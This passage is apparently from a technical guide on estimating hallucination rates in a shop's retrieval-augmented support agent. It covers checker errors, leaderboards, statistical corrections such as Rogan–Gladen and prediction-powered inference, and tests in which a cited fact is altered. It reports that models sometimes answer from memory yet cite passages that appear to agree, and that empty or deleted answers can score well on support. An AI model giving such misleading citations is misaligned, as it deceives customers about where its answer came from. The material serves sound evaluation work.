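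People can also check only some of the labels a model produces. Fadeeva and colleagues used a version of GPT-4o with web search to label claims as true, false or unverifiable. About 90% of its "true" labels were correct, but only about 40% of the others were. They reviewed only the others by hand, which raised the labels' overall accuracy from 78% to 91% for one model's answers. This saved work but left uncorrected any false claims that GPT-4o had labeled true.

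### Current models can make opposite mistakes

Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, tested newer checkers on 2,675 RAGTruth answers. They compared OpenAI's gpt-6-sol, a general language model, with five "decision models", which choose from a fixed list of labels and return a probability for each instead of writing text. Two of the cheap decision models matched gpt-6-sol on balanced accuracy, the average of the first two columns below.

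| Checker | Clean answers passed | Hallucinated answers caught | Balanced accuracy | Cost for 2,675 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pplx (decision model) | 96.8% | 68.5% | 82.7% | $0.09 |
| jev (decision model) | 85.6% | 79.4% | 82.5% | $0.22 |
| gpt-6-sol | 71.2% | 94.1% | 82.7% | $10.97 |

These checkers would give the shop very different results. Suppose 1,000 of its 10,000 weekly replies contain something unsupported. With these error rates, pplx would flag 685 of them and 288 good replies, for an apparent rate of 9.7%. Gpt-6-sol would flag 941 bad replies and 2,592 good ones, for an apparent rate of 35%. Pplx's figure is close to the true 10% only because its missed errors and false alarms nearly cancel out, which they wouldn't do at a different true rate. The shop can correct for this with a validation sample, as the next section explains. Gpt-6-sol would be the better choice for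 finding as many bad replies as possible for people to read, although nearly three quarters of the replies it flagged would be fine.

This comparison also can't establish which checker is best, because Liu and colleagues used RAGTruth's original labels. Those labels mark 943 of the 2,675 answers as containing a hallucination, but the later relabelling found unsupported text in 676 of the others. Scored against the original labels, a checker that matched the new ones exactly would appear to raise false alarms on about 39% of the clean answers. Its balanced accuracy would be only about 80%, lower than that of all three checkers in the table. Some of the answers that gpt-6-sol appeared to flag wrongly therefore probably do contain unsupported text.

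A checker's stated confidence is of limited help in finding its mistakes. Across the five kinds of error in the study, gpt-6-sol gave a confidence of at least 90% for 88% of its decisions. These included 69% of its mistakes, which people would miss if they reviewed only the decisions below 90%. The decision models were mostly less overconfident. When pplx passed its least confident cases to a second decision model, balanced accuracy on RAGTruth rose by two points, to 84.6%. Liu and colleagues used the same test data to choose how many cases to pass on, but results were at most about half a point lower in a check on held-out data.

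### What happens when software acts on the labels

A shop might want to repair bad replies before customers see them. Mulakkayala and colleagues built a system that does this using several checkers, and their results show how the errors accumulate.

A detector based on Llama 2, a model from 2023, checked 2,700 RAGTruth answers and flagged 916 for hallucination. Human annotators had marked a hallucination in 740 of these and none in the other 176. The detector missed another 203 answers that the annotators had marked, so the system never repaired them. These results are from the best of five training runs, one of which failed.

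The system then split the flagged answers into 7,926 claims and had Qwen-2.5-32B score each one. Among the claims the team could match to the human labels, Qwen flagged 86% of the unsupported ones but also 27% of the others, so only 40% of its flags were correct. The answers averaged almost nine claims each, so at least one false flag per answer was very likely. As a result, the system edited 83.5% of the 176 answers the annotators had called clean. Some of these edits may have removed real errors that the annotators missed.

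The choice of threshold explains only part of this. Qwen ranked the claims well, scoring an unsupported claim as more suspicious than a supported one about 88% of the time. But lowering the threshold from 0.50 to 0.10 raised the share of correct flags only from 40% to 46%. A single threshold also sent 50% of the claims in question answering to repair, compared with 34% of those in summaries. A threshold tuned on news summaries may therefore be wrong for the shop.

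The team compared three repairs: deleting the claim, replacing it with text from the source if possible, and rewriting it if possible. Three judges then assessed the results. The table shows, in percentage points, how much each repair reduced the share of answers the judges labeled hallucinated.

| Repair | Text kept | Qwen-2.5-32B | Llama-3.1-70B | Gemma-2-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 64% | 39 | 26 | 4 |
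| Replacement with source text | 75% | 32 | 22 | 3 |
| Rewriting | 80% | 28 | 21 | 1.5 |

All three judges ranked the repairs in the same order, but they differed greatly on the size of the improvement. Kappa between pairs of judges ranged from 0.07 to 0.48. Kappa with the human labels on the unrepaired answers was 0.32 for Qwen, 0.20 for Llama and 0.03 for Gemma, which labeled nearly every answer hallucinated before and after repair. The improvement was largest by Qwen's labels, but Qwen had also selected the claims to repair, so its evaluation was not fully independent. The test was also unusually hard, because the detector had already wrongly flagged every clean answer in it. Still, if the shop had used only one of these judges, it could have concluded that deletion nearly solves the problem or that it hardly helps, depending on the judge.

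### Estimating truth separately for supported and unsupported claims

Deleting unsupported claims also removes true ones. Fadeeva and colleagues developed a method called FRANQ for estimating whether a claim is true. It starts from

P(true) = P(s) × P(true | s) + (1 − P(s)) × P(true | not s),

where s means that the passages support the claim. AlignScore supplies P(s). For long answers, P(true | s) comes from the probability that the agent's model gave to the words of the claim with the passages in its prompt. P(true | not s) comes from the probability that the model gives to the same words when the software removes the passages, which is meant to measure what it knows from training. Because such raw probabilities are unreliable, FRANQ adjusts each of them using labelled claims, with one curve for supported claims and another for unsupported ones.

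Suppose AlignScore scores the claim about the shop's branches at 0.1, and the two adjusted probabilities are 0.95 and 0.7. The estimate is 0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.7, or about 0.73. A check of support alone would have rejected the claim.

The team used the area under the precision-recall curve to measure how well FRANQ finds false claims. A random ranking scores about the share of claims that are false, which is at most about 0.09 for Llama 3B. On that model's long answers, FRANQ scored 0.140 and the best method that ignores support scored 0.117. AlignScore, which checks only support, scored 0.075, so a lack of support was almost useless as a sign that a claim was false. FRANQ's advantage was modest and inconsistent. With Llama 8B it scored 0.081, while a simple measure of the model's uncertainty scored 0.102. On short questions with Llama 3B, it scored 0.631 and the best alternative scored 0.629.

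FRANQ also needs the model's token probabilities, and the team tested it only on models with up to 12 billion parameters. A more basic problem is that the model has probably never seen the shop's current returns policy. It can recognize a well-known fact without the passages, but it would have nothing to compare an out-of-date returns page with.

### Two public leaderboards

A shop choosing a model for its agent might consult leaderboards that use automatic checkers to compare models. One of these, FACTS Grounding, comes from Google, whose subsidiary Kaggle runs the evaluations. Its first version had 1,719 examples, according to Google DeepMind (2024). Each example requires a long answer based only on a supplied document of up to 32,000 tokens. Several judge models check whether the whole answer is grounded, and an answer that doesn't properly address the request counts as wrong even if it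 is grounded.

*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) describes the second version, which keeps the same prompts but uses new judges. Gemini 2.5 Pro led in December 2025 with 74.2%, ahead of the newer Gemini 3 Pro at 69.0%. By March 2026, The Aggregate Digest listed GPT-5.2 first with 76.17%. The top score was 83.6% when Google DeepMind launched the first version in December 2024, but the two versions' scores can't be compared because their judges differ.

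Cheng and colleagues tested candidate judges on 320 human-labelled responses. The percentages they report imply that 252 were grounded and 68 were not.

| Judge | Grounded responses passed | Ungrounded responses caught | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, new prompt | 210 of 252 | 33 of 68 | 75.9% | 65.3 |
| GPT-5, new prompt | 183 of 252 | 46 of 68 | 71.6% | 65.2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, old prompt | 249 of 252 | 10 of 68 | 80.9% | 56.9 |

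The judge with the highest accuracy caught only 10 ungrounded responses, so choosing by macro-F1, as Google did, makes sense. But even the best judge by macro-F1 missed about half of the ungrounded responses. Errors like these make models look more alike than they are. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the only judge, a model that is grounded 90% of the time would score about 80%, and one that is grounded 80% of the time would score about 77%. A panel of judges may do better. It also reduces the effect of any judge favouring models from its own family, a possible bias that the OECD mentions in its description of the benchmark.

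Vectara, a company that sells retrieval-augmented generation software, runs the other leaderboard. Models summarize articles, and the company's own detection model, HHEM, decides which summaries contain hallucinations. Vectara replaced the original articles with a larger, harder set because models had improved. DEV.co's *hallucination leaderboard* reports that the new set has more than 7,700 unpublished articles of 50 to 24,000 words, and that the last update was in May 2026. Keeping the articles private makes it harder to train a model on the test, but prevents outsiders from checking HHEM's labels. The open version of HHEM may behave differently from the one used for the rankings.

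Vectara has also responded to the weaknesses of automatic detection with FaithJudge, a judge whose prompt includes hallucinations that people marked in other models' answers. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* reports that this substantially improves automatic evaluation. For questions that come up every week, the shop could similarly give a judge the mistakes its own labellers have found.

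Both leaderboards supply the document, so neither tests whether an agent finds the right page. They can help the shop choose a few models to try, but small differences in rank mean little.

### Answers that score well by saying little

"You can return your shoes" gets a perfect support score but tells the customer nothing useful. Deletion ranked best in the repair study for a similar reason. An irrelevant replacement can even raise the support score. In one example from Mulakkayala and colleagues, the system replaced an unsupported claim about a restaurant's ambiance with a fully supported sentence from the source about its menu.

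Useful answers can also have low support scores. *DS@GT ARC at LongEval* (2026) compared systems that answer scientific questions. GPT-5.5 generally led on the competition's official measures, but its support score against the sources it cited was only 0.417. A pipeline built to correct answers and citations scored 0.758 on support but lower on the official measures. The paper concludes that GPT-5.5 answered mostly from what it had learned in training. That is plausible, but a low support score shows only that the cited texts didn't contain the claims, not where the claims came from.

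FACTS Grounding deals with empty answers by marking them wrong. *Generate but Verify* (Filice, Haramaty and colleagues, 2025) proposes versions of precision and recall for systems that answer a question and also predict whether their answer is faithful, so that software can fall back on something else when it isn't. The shop can check answers against the lists of required facts from its correctness labels. "You can return your shoes" would then score 100% for support and 0 out of 2 for the vital facts, which are the 30-day limit and the condition that the shoes are unworn. A refusal may contain no claims, which makes its support score 0/0. Some software may record this as 100%, so the shop should leave refusals out of the average.

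## Estimating an error rate from a few human labels and many automatic ones

The shop now has two kinds of labels for a week's claims. People have labelled a random sample of a few hundred, which gives an unbiased but imprecise estimate of the error rate. The checker has labelled every claim, so its estimate is precise, but it is usually wrong. Statistical methods can combine the two by using a validation sample, labelled by both people and the checker, to measure how the checker errs. The improvement over the human labels alone depends on the checker and is often small.

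### Why the raw rate is wrong

The claims a checker passes include supported claims and unsupported ones that it passes by mistake:

observed = sensitivity × true + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true)

Here "true" is the share of claims that people would call supported. Suppose that share is 98%, and the checker correctly labels 95% of supported claims and 95% of unsupported ones. It passes 0.95 × 98% + 0.05 × 2% = 93.2% of the claims and flags the other 6.8% as unsupported, more than three times the true 2%. Most of its flags are false alarms because supported claims far outnumber unsupported ones.

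More automatic labels only narrow the interval around the wrong number. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, simulated a judge with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity that graded 1,000 answers. The usual 95% interval around its raw rate almost never contained the true rate. The exceptions were near a true rate of 75%, where the judge's two kinds of mistake cancel out. In general they cancel when the true rate is

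(1 − specificity) / ((1 − specificity) + (1 − sensitivity)).

The raw rate is too high below that point and too low above it. Because mistakes in opposite directions cancel out, a small overall bias can hide many of them. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), a judge checking whether recommended items were in a catalogue made 8 mistakes in one direction and 16 in the other, but its rate was off by only 4 percentage points.

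Measured changes over time are also too small. The checker in the first section had a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 70%. If the agent improved from 80% supported claims to 95%, that checker's figure would rise only from 82% to about 92%. The checker multiplies every change by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which here is 0.65. This factor, called Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect checker and 0 for one that passes supported and unsupported claims equally often.

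Raw automatic labels can also mislead when comparing two systems, even if they agree closely with human labels. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) simulated comparisons between equally good systems. In one case, the judge's kappa with people was 0.81, but the comparisons showed a "significant" difference about 37% of the time instead of the intended 5%.

### Correcting with sensitivity and specificity

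The equation for the observed rate can be rearranged as

observed = true × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + (1 − specificity).

Solving it for the true rate gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test:

corrected = (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Agnoli and colleagues used this method in their audit of Google's AI-written answers to medical questions. An open-source checker called HallOumi compared 12,175 statements with the pages they cited and classified 5,735 of them, or 47.1%, as supported. The team also labelled 100 statements by hand.

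| | Checker: supported | Checker: unsupported | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **People: supported** | 51 | 16 | 67 |
| **People: unsupported** | 3 | 30 | 33 |
| **Total** | 54 | 46 | 100 |

Sensitivity is 51/67, or 76.1%, and specificity is 30/33, or 90.9%. The corrected rate is

(0.471 + 0.909 − 1) / (0.761 + 0.909 − 1) = 56.7%,

with a published 95% interval of 45.3% to 68.6%. It is higher than the raw rate because the checker rejected 16 statements that people accepted, and accepted only three that people rejected.

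The interval is wide despite the 12,175 automatic labels. Lee and colleagues give the approximate variance as

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − t)² × spec(1 − spec)/m₀ + t² × sens(1 − sens)/m₁] / J²,

where p is the observed rate, t the corrected rate, n the number of automatic labels, and m₀ and m₁ the numbers of unsupported and supported claims in the validation sample. With 12,175 automatic labels the first term almost disappears. The other two remain because sensitivity rests on 67 statements and specificity on 33. Dividing by J², which is 0.45 for this checker, then more than doubles the variance.

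### Correcting with the average error

Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, doesn't need separate estimates of sensitivity and specificity. It starts from the fact that the true rate equals the checker's rate minus the checker's average error. The checker's rate comes from all the claims, and the average error from the validation sample:

estimate = checker's rate on everything − (checker's rate − people's rate, both on the validation sample)

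In the medical audit, the checker passed 54% of the validation sample and people passed 67%, so the checker's average error was −13 points. Subtracting that error from 47.1% gives an estimate of 60.1%. This calculation is not in the audit, and it assumes that the 100 statements were drawn at random from the 12,175.

The variance is the sum of two parts:

p(1 − p)/n + s²/m

Here m is the size of the validation sample and s² is the variance of the checker's error on a single claim. That error is +1 when the checker passes an unsupported claim, −1 when it rejects a supported one, and 0 otherwise. The checker and the people disagreed on 19% of the statements, so s² = 0.19 − 0.13² = 0.173. The standard error is √(0.249/12,175 + 0.173/100), or 4.2 points, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 52% to 68%. Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from the 100 statements in the validation sample.

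### Why the same counts give different answers

The human labels alone give 67%, plus or minus about 9 points. The two corrections give lower figures because the checker passed 54% of the validation sample but only 47.1% of all statements. The pass rate in a random sample of 100 would often differ from the overall rate by that much, since its standard error is about 5 points. But the gap suggests the 100 statements happened to be better supported than the rest, so 67% is probably too high.

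The methods differ in how far they lower it. All of them can be written as

estimate = people's rate − λ × (checker's rate on the validation sample − checker's rate on everything),

with a different λ for each method.

| Method | λ | Estimate | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 0 | 67.0% | 58% to 76% |
| Tuned prediction-powered inference | 0.59 | 62.9% | 56% to 70% |
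| Prediction-powered inference | 1 | 60.1% | 52% to 68% |
| Rogan–Gladen | 1.49 | 56.7% | 45% to 69% |

The estimate from human labels alone makes no adjustment for the 6.9-point gap, while prediction-powered inference subtracts all of it. Rogan–Gladen divides the gap by J before subtracting it, because an imperfect checker shows only part of any real difference. That would be right if the gap were entirely real, but much of it may be chance, in which case dividing by J magnifies noise.

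The tuned version, PPI++, chooses the λ that gives the smallest variance. With yes/no labels, its estimate can be calculated from the rates at which people accepted the statements the checker passed and those it rejected. People accepted 51 of the 54 that it passed and 16 of the 46 that it rejected. Across all the statements, the checker passed 47.1% and rejected 52.9%, so the estimate is 47.1% × 51/54 + 52.9% × 16/46 = 62.9%. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that with a large random validation sample, no standard estimator using the same labels has a smaller variance.

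This checker adds little precision. More than 12,000 automatic labels narrow the interval by about one point on each side, or two with tuning. The Rogan–Gladen interval is actually wider than the one from the 100 human labels alone. Arawjo gives a formula for how many human labels would be as informative as the combination:

effective labels = m / (1 − ρ²(1 − m/N))

N is the total number of items and ρ² is the squared correlation between the checker's labels and people's. In the medical audit ρ² is 0.40, so the 100 human labels combined with the automatic ones give an estimate about as precise as 166 human labels would alone. Based on simulations, Arawjo recommends a ρ² of at least 0.4 and advises against using a checker with a ρ² below 0.2. The checker Agnoli and colleagues used is therefore at the lower end of what is worthwhile, even though its reported kappa of 0.61 sounds respectable.

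### When the checker helps less than nothing

The shop's problem is harder than the medical audit's because most of the shop agent's claims are supported. The table shows standard errors, in percentage points, for 200 random human labels and an unlimited number of automatic ones, based on variance formulas from Chen, Lu and colleagues. The checker has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 70%.

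| True unsupported rate | Human labels alone | Rogan–Gladen | Prediction-powered inference | Tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.8 | 3.1 | 2.2 | 2.1 |
| 10% | 2.1 | 2.7 | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| 5% | 1.5 | 2.6 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| 2% | 1.0 | 2.5 | 1.6 | 0.9 |

At error rates of 5% and below, the shop would do better to ignore the checker than to use either untuned correction. The checker wrongly rejects about 5% of supported claims, so at these rates its false alarms outnumber the real failures it catches, and it adds more noise than information to the corrected estimate. Tuning avoids this loss by shrinking λ, but at a 2% error rate it gains almost nothing over ignoring the checker.

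Lee and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about Rogan–Gladen. With unlimited automatic labels and equal sensitivity and specificity, it can beat human labels alone only if both are above about 85% when the true rate is near 50%. Their formula raises that threshold to about 93% when the true rate is 90%. They tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer, and none was accurate enough. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

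### How the estimators compare in tests

Chen, Lu and colleagues simulated datasets of 2,000 items with about 20, 100 or 200 human labels, and judges that were right 60% to 80% of the time. The 90% intervals around the raw rate often missed the true value, while those from all the corrected methods contained it close to 90% of the time or more. Rogan–Gladen exceeded 90% because its intervals were so wide. For the worst judges, they were about ten times as wide as the tuned method's, and with only 20 labels the estimates were noticeably biased. The tuned method's intervals were typically 35% to 55% narrower than those of ordinary prediction-powered inference.

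They also tested the methods on 414 to 494 Chatbot Arena votes for each of three pairs of models, using 10% of the votes as the validation sample. The tuned intervals were 27 to 30 points wide, compared with 35 to 44 for ordinary prediction-powered inference and 76 to 96 for Rogan–Gladen. But an ordinary 90% interval from the 41 to 49 human votes alone would have been only about 24 to 26 points wide. The judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2, were too inaccurate to help, with a J between 0.14 and 0.46.

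Divekar (2026) got a better result in *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference*, which measured how many of the top four results of a shopping search were relevant. With 30 human-labelled queries, adding labels from Claude 3 Sonnet cut the standard error from 4.45 to 3.50 points, about as much as 18 more human-labelled queries would have. Divekar expects the approach to extend to the factuality of individual claims in an answer, but has not tested it there.

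All of these methods aim for an unbiased estimate, at least in large samples. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, argue that accepting some bias to reduce variance can be worthwhile when there are few human labels. Their method chooses the true rate, sensitivity and specificity that make all the observed labels most probable, but restricts sensitivity and specificity to ranges that the human labels make plausible. It reduced mean squared error by up to about 9%, and by up to about 30% when they also grouped the items by the judge's confidence. After taking the square root, these are reductions in the typical error of at most about 5% and 16%. These gains are useful, but collecting more human labels would achieve the same without the bias.

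### When the checker's error rates change

Lee and colleagues recommend Rogan–Gladen despite its wide intervals because it remains accurate when the share of supported claims changes but the checker's error rates on supported and unsupported claims do not. Suppose the shop's validation sample dates from a month when 95% of claims were supported, and the rate has since fallen to 80%. If the checker still passes 95% of supported claims and 30% of unsupported ones, Rogan–Gladen gives the correct rate, 80%. Prediction-powered inference assumes that the checker's average error has not changed, and gives about 85%. In general, its estimate is off by (1 − J) times the difference between the two true rates. Simulations by Lee and colleagues confirm that only Rogan–Gladen stays unbiased in this situation.

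The argument assumes that the checker passes supported and unsupported claims at the same rates as before. Suppose the shop switches to a model that phrases things less like the help pages, and the checker's sensitivity falls from 95% to 90%. If 90% of the new model's claims are supported, the checker passes 84% of them. Correcting this with the old sensitivity and specificity gives (0.84 + 0.70 − 1)/0.65 = 83%, so the shop would report 17% unsupported claims instead of 10%. The 5-point drop in sensitivity causes a 7-point error because the formula divides by J. Prediction-powered inference with the old labels would also overestimate the share of unsupported claims, at 14.5%.

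*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that error rates can differ this much between models. Two judges graded answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to questions from the exam benchmark MMLU-Pro. One judge, Gemma 4 31B, had a J of 0.64 on one model's answers and 0.67 on the other's in mathematics, but 0.18 and 0.53 in biology. When error rates measured on one model's answers were used to correct both models' biology scores, a comparison favoured the wrong model with high confidence. In simulations with a weak judge and a large difference in J, this shared correction was worse than no correction.

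Lee and colleagues' result is therefore correct, but its main assumption often fails. Fiedler recommends estimating J separately for each model and reporting the difference with an interval. An interval that includes zero doesn't prove the rates are the same, especially with a small sample. The check also needs human labels for each model, which removes much of the saving from sharing labels across models. For the shop, the sensible choice is to label a new random validation sample after each change of model, prompt or checker, and apply the tuned method to it.

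### Samples that mislead the correction

A new validation sample can still mislead if people handpick its claims. If they pick short, clear ones, the checker will make mistakes less often on the sample than on the rest, and neither correction can detect this. If the shop deliberately gives some claims a higher chance of selection, it can weight them as described earlier. The validation claims also have to be separate from those used to improve the checker's prompt. Arawjo warns that even informally adjusting a prompt after reading the checker's mistakes makes the checker look better on those items than it is.

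Even a random sample can give a poor estimate if it contains few unsupported claims. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, the specificity for one catalogue was estimated from three labels, and three of the four corrected rates for that catalogue were below zero. Arawjo sets a minimum of 15 human labels and recommends at least 30. But if 10% of the shop's claims are unsupported, 30 random labels will include only about three unsupported claims, so the shop needs considerably more labels.

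Perfect agreement in a small sample is also misleading. If the checker matches people on all 30 validation claims, s² is zero and prediction-powered inference assumes no checker errors. By the rule of thumb for samples without failures, the checker could still be wrong 10% of the time. Arawjo suggests adding two imaginary claims to the sample, one that the checker wrongly passes and one that it wrongly rejects. Lee and colleagues make a similar adjustment in their interval, adding one success and one failure to the counts used to calculate sensitivity and specificity.

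*Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) describes an automatic check on a restaurant ordering agent that passed all 100 conversations in a batch. People who read the same conversations confirmed 23 distinct defects. When the observed failure rate is zero, the Rogan–Gladen estimate cannot be above zero. Prediction-powered inference instead adds the check's average error on a random validation sample to that zero rate, so its estimate equals the failure rate in the human labels.

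In 125 of 220 conversations, the language model behind this check wrote notes about suspected bugs, but the software didn't use the notes and responded only to crashes and a few fixed rules. No statistical correction can recover information the software discards, so the shop should read a sample of the checker's raw output before correcting its rate.

Zhang and colleagues also warn against mixing units. Their sensitivity, about 20%, was the share of recurring problems that the check caught, whereas a failure rate is a share of conversations. Using that sensitivity in the formula with an observed failure rate of 10% gives a corrected rate between 29% and 56%, depending on the assumed specificity, and they present that range only as an illustration. The shop would make the same mistake if it validated the checker on single claims and then used the results to correct an error rate for whole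 replies.

Claims from the same reply are clustered here too, and the cluster bootstrap can account for this. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses it in a study where GPT-5.4 judged whether pairs of review comments on scientific papers were similar. Each of the 10,000 rounds redraws the papers, draws a new sensitivity and specificity at random to reflect the uncertainty from the 164 human-labelled pairs, and then applies the Rogan–Gladen formula. The sensitivity and specificity draws treat the labelled pairs as independent, which may make the interval too narrow if several came from one paper. The shop should instead redraw whole replies in the validation sample too, because most of the uncertainty comes from that sample.

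Researchers disagree about whether to use such resampling methods with small samples. Fiedler uses the bootstrap throughout. Arawjo advises against it with fewer than 100 items, having found that most bootstrap intervals were too narrow below that size. With 200 labelled replies, the shop can reasonably use a bootstrap interval, but with 40 it would need a formula designed for small samples.

Every method in this section estimates how the labellers would judge all the claims, mistakes included. In the medical audit, only one person judged each of the 100 statements. Zhang and colleagues had two people independently read 80 conversations, and one found defects in 15 and the other in 9. In seven of the eight conversations on which they disagreed, one person had missed a real defect. A correction based on either person's labels would have repeated those omissions across the whole log.

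### Dividing the budget

Once the shop has enough automatic labels, adding more barely improves the estimate. In Divekar's study, with 30 human-labelled queries, 3,000 automatically labelled ones gave almost the same standard error as 60,000. Labelling the 60,000 with Claude 3 Sonnet cost $946, so labelling 3,000 would have cost about $47.

The variance formula for prediction-powered inference shows where to stop. For a fixed budget, the variance is smallest when

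n/m = √((p(1 − p)/s²) × (cost of a human label / cost of an automatic label)).

If the shop's checker erred as often as the one in the medical audit, and human labels cost $2 each and automatic ones $0.004, this would mean about 27 automatic labels for each human one. If the checker were much cheaper, the shop might as well use it to label everything, but the extra labels would probably improve the estimate only a little.

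Kim shows that matching the precision of n* human labels takes at least n*(1 − ρ²) human labels, no matter how many automatic ones are added. To match the precision of 200 human labels when ρ² is 0.7, the shop needs at least 60, and with 2,000 automatic labels it needs 65. With the medical checker's ρ² of 0.40, the minimum would be 120. Improving the checker can therefore save more human work than running it on more claims. The shop has to estimate ρ² from a pilot, and will collect too few human labels if the estimate is too high.

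Human labels add the most information on types of claims where the checker predicts them least accurately. If the checker is nearly always right about delivery times, a human label on such a claim mostly confirms what the shop could have guessed. For groups with similar failure rates, the best number of human labels for each is proportional to the group's size times √(1 − ρ²), with ρ² measured inside the group. In Kim's example, two groups of 500 items have a ρ² of 0.8 and 0.3. Matching the precision of 200 human labels alone then takes 33 labels from the first group and 61 from the second, 94 in all. Sampling both groups at the same rate would take about 101.

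That modest saving is typical. Kim found a reduction of up to 12.9% when the checker was very good in one group and nearly useless in the other (ρ² of 0.8 and 0.1), but barely 2% for a smaller gap (0.6 and 0.3). Dividing the labels badly can waste far more of them. In the same example, taking 150 labels from the group the checker already predicts well and 45 from the other gives no more precision than the 94 well-placed labels.

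The checker's verdict can also define the groups. In the medical audit, people agreed with the checker on 51 of the 54 statements it passed, but on only 30 of the 46 it rejected. Given these rates and the size of each group, about 70 of the next 100 human labels should go to rejected statements and 30 to passed ones. The standard error would then be about 3.6 points, compared with 3.8 if the groups were sampled in proportion to their size. The shop would have to draw at random within each group and weight the results by group size, as with its flagged and unflagged traces. It also couldn't calculate sensitivity and specificity directly from this sample, because rejected statements would be overrepresented.

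## Experiments that test whether the answer depended on the documents

Suppose a shop's returns page reads "30 days", and the agent answers "30 days" with a link to the page. The page supports the answer, but many shops allow 30 days, so the model may have learned the figure in training and answered without using the page. Testing for reliance, which is whether the page caused the answer, requires changing the documents and running the agent again.

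### Why comparing texts can't show reliance

A checker compares the claim with the passage, and neither text changes if the model remembered "30 days" instead of copying it from the page. The checker therefore has to give the same verdict in both cases. A better checker would have the same problem because the texts don't show how the model produced the answer.

An agent's citation doesn't show that its answer depended on the cited document. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call a citation faithful only if the agent retrieved the document, the document supports the statement, and the document causally influenced the statement. A model can instead answer from memory and then cite a document that seems to agree, which they call post-rationalization. A customer who follows such a citation finds the right rule on the page and can't tell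 that the model answered from memory.

Their definition suggests two experiments. Altering the relevant fact in the cited document should change the answer or make the model use other evidence. Adding irrelevant text should not change the citation as long as the answer stays the same.

### Changing "30 days" to "45 days"

The shop can run the alteration test on a stored trace. It replaces "30 days" with "45 days" everywhere in the model's input, including page titles and other retrieved pages, and has the model answer again. The agent mustn't repeat the search, because it would find the original page. Questions that contain the number, such as "Do I really have 30 days?", are unsuitable because the model could take the answer from the question.

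| New answer | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| "45 days" | The answer depends on the passage. |
| "30 days" | The model answered from memory, rejected the new figure as implausible, or found the old one in text the shop forgot to change. |
| "The page gives 45 days, but this may be a mistake" | The model used the passage and also had an expectation from training. |
| "45 days, so until 2 June" | The period depends on the passage, but the deadline doesn't. For shoes delivered on 3 May, it should now be 17 June. |
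| "60 days", or a refusal | The edit affected the answer, but the result doesn't show where "30 days" came from. |

A model's output is partly random, so the shop should also rerun the unaltered prompt several times. If the agent answers "30 days" in all ten unaltered runs and "45 days" in nine of ten altered ones, the edit almost certainly caused the difference.

Removing the passage instead tests whether the agent can answer without it. If the agent then says it doesn't know the return period, it needed the passage. If it still answers "30 days", the model can produce the figure without the passage, but it may have taken the figure from the passage when it was there.

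### How often models ignore an altered fact

In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) ran the alteration test on six open models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. The models answered 800 questions from Wikipedia passages. Whenever an answer and its passages shared a number, usually a year, the researchers changed that number throughout the passages and asked the question again. They discarded cases in which the new answer contained neither the original number nor its replacement.

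The models kept the original value in 1.2% to 15.7% of the remaining cases. Among five sizes of Qwen2.5, the rate rose from 1.2% for the smallest model to 13.3% for the largest. Llama 3.1 8B had the highest rate, almost twice that of the similarly sized Qwen model. The models usually cited passages even when they answered from memory. In one case, the altered passages gave 1866 as the year the Seljuk Empire began. Qwen 7B answered 1037, the original year, and cited two of those passages.

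These rates depend on how far the new year is from the true one.

| Change to the year | Qwen 7B kept the original | Qwen 14B kept the original |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 5 years | 4.6% | 8.5% |
| 18 to 40 years | 8.2% | 13.3% |
| 120 to 200 years | 16.3% | 17.6% |

A model should reject an absurd date, so the smallest change gives the fairest measure of its reliance on the documents. In the shop example, "45 days" is therefore a better test value than "3,000 days". Qwen 14B often detected the edits. In about a quarter of its cases, it gave the altered value but added an objection, such as that 2029 seemed too late for the last season of the television series *Jersey Shore*. Abbas and colleagues count these answers as based on the passages. Without them, the model's rate would be 20.0% instead of 13.3%.

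Incomplete edits can distort the result even more. In an earlier version of the experiment, the researchers changed the passages but not their titles, so a model could still read the year in "2016 Summer Olympics". Fixing this lowered Qwen 7B's rate from 18.7% to 8.2%. The shop would make the same mistake if it edited a page but left its title as "Our 30-day returns promise".

The experiment also shows why removing passages and altering them can give different results. Qwen 7B could give the original value for 220 claims without any passages, so a removal test would suggest that it didn't need the documents for these. But when the passages gave a different value, it followed them for 191 of the 220. Knowing a fact did make the model more likely to ignore the passage (13.2% of the time, against 2.9% for facts it didn't know).

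Abbas and colleagues conclude that checks of support inherently cannot detect answers from memory, partly because four small entailment models separated these answers from the others no better than chance. Their experiment is weak evidence for this, because the entailment models were given the altered passages. When Qwen 7B kept an original value, the passage it cited never contained that value, so a good checker should have detected the contradiction. The result mainly shows that these entailment models fail to detect changed numbers. Their conclusion still holds for unaltered documents, where the passage and the remembered claim agree.

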